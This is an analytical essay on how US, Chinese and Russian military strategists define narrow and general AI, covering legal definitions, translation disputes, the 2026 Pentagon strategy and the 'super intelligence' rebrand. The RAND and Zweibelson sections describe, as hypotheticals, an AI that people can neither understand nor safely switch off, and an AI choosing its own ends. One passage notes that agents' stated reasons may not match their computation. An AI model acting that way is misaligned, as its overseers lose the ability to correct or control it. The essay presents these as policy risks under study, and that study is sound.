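# How US, Chinese and Russian military strategists think about narrow and general artificial intelligence

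## The terms, and which military texts carry weight

Strategists in the United States, China and Russia write about two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Narrow AI performs one task or a limited set of tasks. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across most intellectual tasks. All three countries' armed forces already use narrow AI, for instance to sort military intelligence and guide drones. Strategists variously predict general AI, hope for it or warn of it, and they disagree about when it might come and what it would change in war.

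A program that finds tanks in drone video is an example of narrow AI. Engineers train it on thousands of labelled pictures, and it then draws a box around each likely tank in a new frame and attaches a probability. It may work faster than any analyst, but it cannot tell a retreat from a regrouping, because it produces only boxes and probabilities. A general AI could plan the campaign in which those tanks matter, write the software that links the drones to the guns, and negotiate the ceasefire. It would do all of this about as well as capable people do, even though the jobs draw on very different knowledge.

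Narrow AI is also called "weak" or "specialised" AI. "Strong AI" is the usual Russian term, also common in Chinese, for AI at or near general human ability, but philosophers use it to mean a machine that has a mind. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. The US government's "super intelligence" is much broader. It has been the official name for all AI since September 2026, including narrow systems such as those that find tanks.

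### Why language models fit the old division badly

The division between narrow and general AI suits programs that each do one job, but not large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. The same model can translate an intercepted message, summarise a supply report and write computer code, so "narrow" is a poor description. But its skill is uneven, and it may beat specialists at one task yet fail at another that a junior officer finds easy.

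Researchers call such a profile "jagged", and several have tried to measure it. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning its breadth and depth of ability, at least match those of a well-educated adult. They gave AI systems the kinds of tests psychologists give people, and found the systems of that time narrower than educated adults overall but far better on some tasks. Long-term memory, which a campaign planner would need every day, was among the systems' greatest weaknesses.

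*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a finer scale, which scores a system against a sample of people on ten mental faculties, such as reasoning and attention. A system might fall below the median person on some faculties, beat the median on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. A writer could reasonably call a system "general" at either of the last two levels. In military terms, that is the difference between having an average staff officer in every department and having an outstanding one in each.

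*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this way of defining the goal. It argues that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, and that a definition built on "cognitive tasks" leaves out physical ones such as moving about. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. The point about physical tasks is relevant to armies, since a system could pass every written test and still be unable to get a truck across a ditch.

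Strategists tend to use looser wording. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes AGI as AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. It doesn't specify how wide a variety or which humans to compare against. Two officers can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

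### Russian and Chinese terms

Russia officially defined weak and strong AI in a national strategy that President Vladimir Putin approved by decree in October 2019. The decree, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), contrasts *slabyy* (weak) AI, which solves only highly specialised problems, with *universalnyy (silnyy)*, "universal (strong)", AI. Strong AI can, like a person, solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. The English version published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), replaces "universal" with the more familiar "artificial general intelligence". Another decree in February 2024 added a separate definition of strong AI, according to DataGuidance's *Russia*.

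Putin has used the term more loosely. In a December 2024 speech, he linked strong AI to progress in machine reasoning (Kremlin transcript, 2024). *Putin says 'strong AI' may appear soon*, a report by the state news agency TASS, describes strong AI as AI that could outmatch humans in key activities. That is a more demanding standard than the "like a person" of 2019, and closer to superintelligence.

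Russian officers also use an older term, "automated control system" (ASU, from the Russian initials), which is easy to mistake for AI. It means a computer system for command, of a type that dates from Soviet times. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Matti Puranen and Juha Kukkola, 2025), a comparison of Chinese and Russian military writing, explains that even the most developed of these systems follow rules that people fixed in advance and do not learn. A Russian article about "automating" command may therefore not be about AI at all.

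Chinese distinguishes weak from strong AI (*ruo* and *qiang rengong zhineng*), and specialised AI (*zhuanyong rengong zhineng*) from *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). The last term is ambiguous because *tongyong* can mean "general" or "all-purpose", so it can refer to artificial general intelligence or to AI with many uses.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's programme for 2026 to 2030, encourages the exploration of development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the meaning of this aim depends on how the term is translated. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* uses "Artificial General Intelligence", which makes human-level machines an official research aim. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Paul Triolo also reads the term as AGI, but Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI", which makes the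 aim flexible software for many users. Euclera's translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, uses "general AI", which could mean either.

In the plan's next sentence, the planners promote *tongyong* large models alongside models for particular industries, and both translations give *tongyong* as "general-purpose". Translating the word the same way in both sentences would favour Costigan. But the planners want to *explore paths towards* the technology in the earlier sentence and to *promote* the large models, which would be odd if both were the same kind of product. The earlier term most likely means something beyond today's models, with no commitment on how far beyond.

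William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two analysts at CSET, think the ambiguity is overblown. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, an interview with Mercy Kuo, they trace the Chinese phrase to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the idea his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. They have studied thousands of Chinese documents and find that authors use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Yet CSET's own translators chose "general purpose artificial intelligence" for Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an article about the Chinese AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu. Even if Wang meant AGI when he proposed the phrase, an official drafting industrial policy twenty years later may mean something else by it. Some Chinese scholars blend the two senses. Lu (2026), in *A Comparative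 Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes AGI as a "general-purpose" system that can learn and reason across fields.

The reading matters because it affects the dispute over Beijing's aims. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* is at one end of that dispute, and Kyle Chan (2026), who told a congressional committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal, is at the other.

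Some authors in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, avoid doubt about translation by writing "AGI" in Latin letters. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, did this in the official newspaper *PLA Daily* in January 2025. They used the Chinese phrase once and "AGI" after that, which an editor's note explained as intelligence on a par with that of humans. But they also called large language models a representative form of AGI, so the abbreviation shows which concept they meant but not what would qualify as AGI. In an afterword to the same article, Ye Chaoyang returned to the Chinese phrase and contrasted it with "specialised" AI, where "general-purpose" is at least as good a translation.

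### Generality, autonomy and authority

Military texts often conflate three properties that can vary independently. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Autonomy is how much it does without human intervention. Authority is what people allow it to decide.

A landmine is autonomous but not intelligent. It can sit for years without an operator and explode when something presses on it. Whoever laid it has also given it the authority to kill, since no person will review that decision. A language model that drafts orders for a staff officer, by contrast, can do many things but acts only on request and makes no decisions.

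| System | Generality | Autonomy | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | None | Complete once armed | Kills whoever sets it off |
| Tank-finding program | One task | Runs unattended on a video feed | None: an analyst decides |
| Ship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode | One task | Tracks and fires without an operator | Fires within limits the crew has set |
| Language model drafting orders | Many tasks, unevenly | Responds to requests | None: an officer signs |
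| Imagined campaign planner | Most intellectual tasks | Depends on its design | Depends on its commanders |

Definitions of general AI differ on whether they include autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of such definitions, finds that the "well-educated adult" test omits autonomous action and leaves open whether performance on request is enough. Russia's 2019 strategy, by contrast, includes autonomy. In the CSET translation, its list of techniques aimed at strong AI and other new products begins with "the autonomous solution of various problems."

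Forecasts blur these scales further. Puranen and Kukkola cite two Chinese authors, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, who imagine a final phase of military AI in which general systems take charge of whole formations and decide for themselves how to design and conduct operations. Generality, autonomy and authority all reach their maximum together in that forecast, but they don't have to. A government could use a general system only as an adviser, or let swarms of simple drones choose their own targets. An article about autonomous drones is therefore weak evidence of interest in general AI, even if it often uses the word "intelligent".

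### How much each text can show

A military text's value as evidence of policy depends on who issued it and whom it binds. Laws and directives carry the most weight, followed by published strategies, academy textbooks, official newspapers, journal articles and officers' own essays.

Laws and directives set out what officials must do. American ones are mostly public. Congress passes a defence authorisation act each year, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) issues directives such as 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Russian presidential decrees also bind ministries, though the 2019 AI decree deals mainly with the civilian economy. In China, the most important text for the PLA is its "military strategic guidelines", which it does not publish in full, so outsiders piece them together from speeches, strategies and textbooks. According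 to Puranen and Kukkola, the current guidelines describe the prevailing form of war as informatized warfare, which relies on sensors, networks and precision weapons. PLA theorists expect intelligentized warfare, in which AI has the central role, to replace it.

A published strategy shows what a government wants others to believe about its priorities, and often where it will spend money. The Pentagon has issued several on AI. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for AI in the armed forces in 2022. China published a national AI plan in 2017, and its military strategies of 2015 and 2019 mention AI briefly. Puranen and Kukkola noted in late 2025 that China had not published a strategy for military AI. The PLA may well have an unpublished one.

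Textbooks show what officers learn and which vocabulary their superiors accept. The National Defence University's *Science of Military Strategy* is the standard Chinese example. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* reports that Russian military scientists produced a teaching aid on forecasting in 2016 for distribution to all relevant institutions, on the orders of Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff. American war colleges have no single textbook of that standing, and official doctrine manuals carry more weight.

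A newspaper article carries more weight when its author is explaining a decision than when the author is exploring an idea. Editors at *PLA Daily* check articles against Party and military positions, so an essay there on AGI shows that the subject is permissible, but not that anyone has adopted the essay's conclusions. An article that Major General Andrei Sterlin wrote in August 2020 for *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Russian defence ministry's newspaper, is much closer to policy because he was commenting on a nuclear doctrine already in force. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes this case in a survey of who shapes Russian strategy. The United States has no real equivalent to these two newspapers, since *Stars and Stripes* is funded by the Pentagon but editorially independent.

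Journal articles are the hardest texts to weigh. *Voyennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought") is the official journal of Russia's General Staff, and its contributors belong to a tradition of forecasting. According to Jamestown, Russia's leaders connect that tradition to procurement and force structure. Puranen and Kukkola are more cautious, writing that while theorists described futuristic wars, the Russian military kept preparing for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence. CEPA's analysts add that weak industry and poor organisation keep theory from reaching the battlefield. These accounts are compatible if planners read the journals but lack the means to act on them. In China, academics propose dates for the stages of intelligentized warfare, while official texts give none for its full arrival, so a date in a Chinese journal is its author's own estimate. Articles in American journals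 such as *Joint Force Quarterly* also carry a notice that the views are the contributors' own.

An officer's essay is evidence of one person's view, and how much weight it carries depends on how risky it was to publish. American officers criticise policy in print fairly freely, so a bold article on AGI is weak evidence of the Pentagon's plans. According to CEPA, Russian military thinkers avoid openly contradicting the official line and veil their criticism, so agreement among them may reflect caution. On the character of future war, however, Puranen and Kukkola find Russian terminology more varied and contested than Chinese, because the PLA and Party leadership define the official Chinese concept.

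All three countries keep secret their war plans, the test results of their best systems and many of the limits on what machines may decide. The United States publishes far more of the rest, so a count of references to AGI would partly measure openness. Public texts are also better evidence of ambition than of capability, and some are written with foreign readers in mind. Some are also dated. The articles that Puranen and Kukkola collected stop in October 2024, and a Chinese or Russian officer who dismissed general AI in 2021 was judging much weaker AI than today's.

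## How the Pentagon defines AI by what it does

American defence law and Pentagon policy define AI by the tasks it performs, and their main definitions do not separate narrow AI from general AI. A program that finds tanks in drone video counts as AI, and so would a machine that could plan a whole military campaign. However, the directive on autonomous weapons sorts weapons by what they do without an operator, and a presidential order of June 2026 singles out the most capable commercial models. Congress has also told the Pentagon to form a committee on general AI, but it did not change the legal definition of "artificial intelligence".

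### Three definitions, tested on two systems

These definitions cover both the tank-finding program, which is an image classifier, and the kind of agent that companies sold in 2026. Such an agent is a language model that takes a goal, breaks it into steps, uses other software and adjusts its plan as needed. If a logistics officer tells it to get fuel to a brigade by Thursday, it reads the road reports, checks stocks in several databases, drafts a convoy schedule, and revises the schedule when a bridge closes.

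Congress wrote the oldest of the definitions into section 238 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which became law in August 2018. The section put the Pentagon's AI work under one senior official, and it describes five things that count as AI:

- a system that works in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from data and improves;
- a system that solves tasks calling for human-like abilities such as perception, planning or communication;
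- a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, that approximates a cognitive task;
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts to achieve goals.

The list combines rival schools of thought about AI without choosing among them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, sorts definitions of AI by whether the machine should think or act, and by whether it should do so like a human or with ideal rationality. A system has to fit only one of the five descriptions to qualify, and because Congress wrote that the term "includes" them, a system that fits none might qualify too.

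The tank finder fits several of the five descriptions of AI in section 238. It learned from labelled pictures, performs a task that requires human-like perception, and is a neural network. The fuel-planning agent arguably fits all five, and it is the only one of the two that clearly matches the description of software that plans and acts to achieve goals. Section 238 could therefore be used to distinguish the two systems, but Congress attached no consequence to the difference. A system that fits one description has the same legal status as a system that fits all five. The description of systems that think or act "like a human" comes closest to general AI, but even that one covers the tank finder because it mentions neural networks.

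The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, whose public summary came out in February 2019, defines AI much more briefly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that "normally require human intelligence", such as recognising patterns, drawing conclusions and taking action. The tank finder recognises patterns. The agent draws conclusions about roads and stocks, and acts on them if someone has connected it to the dispatch system. The strategy does not specify how many such tasks a machine must perform, so a machine that can do one is AI in the same sense as a machine that can do all of them. The word "normally" is also ambiguous, because once every army uses software to spot tanks, it is no longer obvious that spotting tanks normally requires human intelligence. The Pentagon replaced this strategy in 2023, but the definition still appears in discussions of military AI.

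The most important definition today dates from January 2021, when Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of another defence authorisation act. It defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual surroundings (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)). The system perceives its surroundings, automatically turns those perceptions into a model, and uses the model to produce options. Presidents have used this wording repeatedly. Trump's January 2025 order on American AI dominance adopts it by reference (Federal Register, 2025).

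Both test systems also meet this definition. People gave each system its objective. The tank finder's boxes are predictions, and the agent's convoy schedule is a recommendation if an officer has to sign it, or a decision if no signature is required.

| Definition | The tank finder qualifies because | The agent qualifies because | Line between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238 (2018) | It learns from data and perceives | It also plans and acts to achieve goals | Visible in the list, with no legal effect |
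| 2018 Pentagon strategy | It recognises patterns | It draws conclusions and takes action | None |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (2021) | It makes predictions | It makes recommendations or decisions | None |

The 2021 legal definition of AI requires "human-defined objectives". An agent already sets small goals for itself, such as finding another route when a bridge closes, and a lawyer would reasonably treat these as part of an officer's order. But read literally, the definition would exclude a system that chose its own overall aims, which is the kind that most worries people who write about general AI.

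That weakness comes from a 2019 definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Congress followed closely. In November 2023 the OECD dropped the requirement that humans define a system's objectives, since a system may pick up objectives implicitly from its training. It also added "content" to the list of outputs, because programs that generate text and pictures had become common. Congress has made neither change. A program that fabricates video for a deception operation therefore fits the American definition less clearly than the tank finder does, though a court would probably find a way to include it.

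### Two earlier attempts to describe a progression

Twice in the past decade, bodies close to the Pentagon described AI as moving from one kind to another. Neither description became a rule, and both are now out of date.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, divided AI into three "waves". John Launchbury, then head of its information office, set out the scheme in a 2017 talk, *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. He scored each wave on its ability to perceive, learn, abstract and reason.

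In the first wave, experts write down what they know as rules, and a computer reasons from them. Tax software works this way. It handles complicated returns well because tax law is already a set of rules, but it learns nothing from the returns it processes. First-wave systems also work poorly in the physical world. DARPA had seen this in its 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles, in which no entrant got further than about eight miles. A vehicle following rules could not reliably tell a dark rock from a shadow.

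Second-wave systems, such as the tank finder, learn statistical patterns from large collections of examples. Five vehicles finished the 2005 race, an improvement Launchbury credited to probabilistic methods. These systems perceive and learn well but reason little, and they make mistakes that no person would. Launchbury showed a picture of a baby holding a toothbrush, which a captioning program had described as a boy with a baseball bat. He called such systems impressive on average but unreliable in individual cases, which a targeting officer has to care about.

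In 2017, the third wave was an aspiration. Its systems would build models that explain what they observe and adapt to context. A second-wave program needs tens of thousands of examples to learn to read handwritten digits. A third-wave program would model how a hand forms each digit, could learn from a few examples, and could explain which strokes led it to read a "4". In September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion, to develop such systems.

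A third-wave system did not have to be general. It might understand handwriting in this deeper way and be able to do nothing else. The scheme still described a change in kind and gave researchers something to look for. It has aged badly because it tied each set of abilities to a method of construction, so anyone waiting for a new method would have missed the new abilities. Developers build the agents of 2026 with second-wave methods, training them on vast amounts of data, yet the agents do much of what Launchbury reserved for the third wave. They pick up a new task from a handful of examples, adjust when circumstances change, and offer reasons for their answers, though those reasons do not always match the computation that produced the answers.

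The second attempt came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in the same 2018 act that contains section 238, and gave it the same five-part definition. Former Google head Eric Schmidt was its chair, and former deputy secretary of defence Robert Work was vice-chair. Most of its final report, published in March 2021, was about narrow AI and how to buy more of it. The commission wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

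The commission listed progress towards "more general" AI among the research directions that deserved public money. It expected that machines with more general abilities would bring new uses, possibly in sudden leaps, as well as new risks. It advised the government to monitor such advances and to invest in keeping AI in line with American goals and values, but it gave no test for recognising such an advance. The commission closed later in 2021, so it could not do the monitoring itself.

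### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, issued the current strategy, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, as a memorandum on January 9, 2026. It aims to build an "AI-first" military quickly. Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, and wanted the first demonstrations by July 2026.

| Project | Purpose |
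|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with AI, and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from campaign planning to strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations, with faster feedback between simulation and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence turns into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Deterrence that adjusts pressure on an adversary and measures the result |
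| GenAI.mil | Commercial language models for the department's roughly three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | A standard way to build agents for office work |

The strategy does not list general AI as a goal, and Hegseth set no test for recognising it. Every project has an assigned job. Even so, the list of projects goes well beyond narrow AI as people understood it in 2018. Through GenAI.mil, the department gives the same model to lawyers, mechanics and intelligence analysts, and expects it to be useful to all of them.

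Agent Network is the most ambitious project because it includes campaign planning, which would seem to need a general AI. Hegseth's project description lists campaign planning alongside battle management as a function for agents to support. An agent could help without planning a campaign by itself, and a staff might use it only to check fuel figures. But the project doesn't define where helping with planning ends and doing it begins. If agents took over more of the planning each year, the department could keep using the same description.

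The strategy's demand for fast deployment makes that gradual change more likely. Hegseth wanted the military to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including rules on testing and certification. Contracts were to allow "any lawful use" of the technology. In the memorandum, Hegseth judged that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

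The 30-day rule is reasonable in that staff officers who have a two-year-old model at work and a new one on their phones will be tempted to use their phones, and an adversary may not wait for a longer approval process. But 30 days is very little time to learn what a new model can do, and developers often discover abilities after release. A change in kind could now reach the armed forces as a routine software update, without the years of trials under the old pattern of procurement in which somebody might have noticed it.

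### Frontier models in the orders and memoranda

Presidents have come closer than the Pentagon to classifying AI by ability, although they have distinguished only "frontier" models, the most capable of their day, from the rest. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports from companies whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 used performance rather than computation, describing a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge, as judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability.

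"General-purpose" there meant only that a model had many uses, and such models already existed. A model could also leave the frontier without losing any ability, because a better one had appeared, whereas a general AI would still be general after rivals surpassed it.

Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). A presidential memorandum cannot amend a statute, so the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) remained in force.

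On June 2 of the same year Trump also signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a voluntary scheme for developers of frontier models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a working group that includes the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury is to develop a secret benchmark. The NSA then tests new models against it and decides which count as frontier. Developers can ask whether a model still in progress is likely to qualify.

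This is a concrete threshold based on what a model can do, and the NSA is responsible for applying it. Whether it measures generality depends on what the benchmark tests. A benchmark made up of hacking problems would flag a model that excels only at hacking, but miss a broadly capable planning model with modest hacking skills. One that sampled many kinds of intellectual work would come much closer to researchers' definitions of general AI. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot tell which kind the NSA is using.

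### "Super intelligence"

A few months later, the administration renamed all of this technology. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that Trump announced on September 22, 2026 that he wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He said "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order to agencies cites no other consultation.

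Trump signed the order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on September 29. It directs executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes a passage stating that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting.

The order uses the old definition of AI to define super intelligence, as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Any program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes therefore counts as super intelligence, which is very far from what researchers mean by the word.

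The administration says the old name no longer fits the technology. The order says frontier systems do far more than copy or automate single human abilities, and that they help people in science, medicine and "nearly every other domain". This claim about breadth comes closer to a claim about general AI than anything in the Pentagon's definitions, but it concerns only frontier systems, while the order's definition covers the technology as a whole. Trump and his staff have also presented the new term as a sign of commitment to developing the technology faster than America's adversaries do.

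The law firm Wiley advised its clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies covered by federal law. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless amended. Wiley saw a practical risk that federal language could diverge from that of state laws and international technical standards. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, widened that gap within a day by ordering state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

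The definition may still change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress to enact, along with any changes to the existing definition of AI. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), which tracks the order, put the deadline at November 28. No draft appears to have become public by early December. A definition that covered only systems above some level of ability would give American law the kind of line it has so far lacked. If Kratsios proposed the present wording under a new heading, the law would lose a useful word without gaining that line.

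The Pentagon followed on November 13, when it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and a web address at SI.mil. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, called the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and said, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." In the statement, which Newsroom America carried as *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Stanley said the office's mission is to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority in every domain.

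Stanley's claim about prototypes concerns how widely the armed forces use AI, and even a simple tool can be widely used. Out of context, though, it reads like an announcement that the Pentagon has superintelligence. The office's work also continued as before, including its support for the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. The January goal of an "AI-first" force is now an "SI-First" one. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, states that the new term marks no technological milestone. Some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

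The renaming makes American texts harder to use as evidence. A search for "super intelligence" in Pentagon documents from 2026 will mostly turn up logistics software and chatbots. Inside the Suits found that the White House fact sheet on the order refers to the previous administration's "SI policies", though officials at the time did not call them that. Giella found a State Department page that introduces an initiative as an effort on super intelligence and then calls the technology AI four times. The renamed office also tells the public less about itself than it used to. Vincent reports that its website now names only two officials and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven.

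Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed separate terms. He predicted that Congress would keep using "artificial intelligence" and would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model at or close to "the high bar of super intelligence". This would restore the distinction the order erased, but only if someone defined that bar.

### What functional definitions gain and lose

Defining AI by what it does is practical because the definition still applies when the technology changes. Congress wrote section 238 before language models could write a convincing page of prose, but it covers the fuel-planning agent without amendment. DARPA's waves, which depended partly on how engineers build a system, were out of date within a few years. Functional definitions can also need revision, as the OECD's did, but the OECD changed only a few words.

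A broad definition is also harder to evade. If special testing applied only to "general" AI, contractors would have a strong incentive to argue that their products were not general, and because today's systems are uneven, they could always find a task that the product failed. The dispute could last years while the system was in use. A definition that covers both the tank finder and the agent prevents this. A very simple system that controls a missile battery also deserves more caution than a far more capable one that can only write memos, so much of what a commander needs to know is about function, such as whether the system can fire, how often it is wrong and who can switch it off.

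A definition this broad does not show when a system has gained an important new capability. If the monthly replacement for the model inside Agent Network could do something its predecessor could not, such as run a week of operations across a theatre without losing track of them, both versions would still be AI under section 9401(3). The definition would not require anyone to repeat the safety tests, reconsider which decisions the system may take, or tell Congress. Other rules might, if they were written with this case in mind. With a 30-day deadline and a board that can waive testing requirements, the new capability could easily go unchecked.

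Defenders of the present approach can fairly reply that a definition only needs to settle which systems the law covers, and that warnings belong in separate rules. Officials could base the triggers in those rules on what a system can do, without having to agree on what general AI is. For example, they could require a new review once a system can plan and carry out a multi-day operation without human help. The NSA's benchmark for frontier models is already a trigger of this kind, but it classifies the models that companies submit under a voluntary scheme. A military system can also gain new abilities when engineers connect an approved model to more data, software and weapons.

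## The American case for treating general AI as a threshold

Some American strategists and members of Congress think general AI would differ in kind from today's military tools, and that the Pentagon must plan for it before it arrives. Better software for finding tanks does a familiar job faster, but a machine that could do most intellectual work might design weapons, plan campaigns and improve its own software, all at the same time. They therefore see general AI as a threshold, and think an armed force that waits until a rival crosses it will have no doctrine, budget or rules of control ready.

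The argument for planning early is that budgets and doctrine change slowly. The Pentagon starts work on a budget about two years before it can spend the money, and officers can take years to revise a doctrine manual. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, a new model could reach the staff long before either process began to account for it.

Army Major Hopkins expressed this view early, in a student thesis in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The thesis represented only Hopkins's own views, but within about three years RAND and a commission that advises Congress had taken up the subject, and it had appeared in the annual defence act.

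### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, two researchers at RAND, made the best-known version of the case in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). RAND is a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon. They think the government needs a strategy that would hold up under great uncertainty, because general AI could plausibly come soon, though they don't predict that it will, and its effects could be large.

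The most dramatic problem is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Mitre and Predd imagine an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer networks that its owner could launch a cyberattack that left the enemy unable to retaliate in kind.

General AI could also shift power between countries without producing a decisive weapon. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but only one uses them to redesign its shipyards and supply system. After some years, that country might build ships at twice its rival's rate. The advantage would come from how well institutions used the technology, so the country that invented it might not be the one that gained.

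Another problem is that amateurs could acquire weapons of mass destruction. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill as well as published knowledge, and few people have both. An AI that tutored novices and explained each failure could enable small groups that now lack the training to build such weapons.

Mitre and Predd also consider an AI that acts in its own right. People might let it run a power grid, come to depend on it, and find that they could neither understand its decisions nor safely switch it off. Some officials share this worry. DiMolfetta (2026) reports a survey in which dozens of serving and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. Dozens of officials are too few to show how common the view is across so large an organisation, but some people inside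 it do hold it.

The remaining problem is instability, which could begin well before anyone has general AI. An intelligence agency might mistake a rival's new data centre for the last stage of a secret programme, even if the rival were nowhere near success, and advise its own government to act while it still could.

Trying to solve one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government that rushes to build the wonder weapon first gives its rival more reason to panic. Mitre and Predd therefore want officials to judge any strategy against all five problems.

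Some of the five problems don't require general AI, however. A model that excelled only at hacking could carry out the cyberattack, and one that knew little beyond biology could coach the amateur. Because AI systems have such uneven skills, some of the dangers associated with general AI may come years before a machine that matches people across most intellectual work, and a planner who waited for such a machine would prepare for them too late.

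### Whether existing strategy would still work

Mitre and Predd describe general AI in terms that defence planners already use, such as first strikes, proliferation and the balance of power. But Ben Zweibelson, a retired Army officer who writes on military theory, argues in a February 2026 article published by Marine Corps University Press that existing strategic frameworks cannot contain general AI.

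Deterrence is a good test of that claim. American planners deterred the Soviet Union by threatening things its leaders valued, including their cities and their hold on power. They could guess what those leaders feared because the leaders were human. An AI with aims of its own might value nothing that planners knew how to threaten, and copies of it might survive the loss of any one data centre. Officers also learn to make strategy by connecting ends, which political leaders choose, with ways and means. That method would be harder to apply to a machine that chose its own ends, because planners could not treat it simply as a means.

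These difficulties come from autonomy more than from generality. A general AI that only answered requests would fit the old frameworks fairly well, because it would work like a very large and very good staff. Strategists have also rebuilt their ideas before. In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the atomic bomb had changed the main purpose of armed forces from winning wars to averting them, and over the next two decades he and others worked out a theory of nuclear deterrence. But Brodie could study the effects of the weapon he was writing about, while strategists who write about general AI can study only its predecessors, whose abilities are uneven.

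### The call for a Manhattan Project

If general AI is a threshold, one response is to try to cross it first. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, made this the top recommendation of its November 2024 annual report. It asked Congress to fund a programme to race to general AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

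The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud-computing and data-centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defence to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programmes. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so a company that made electrical transformers might have had to supply an AI data centre before a hospital.

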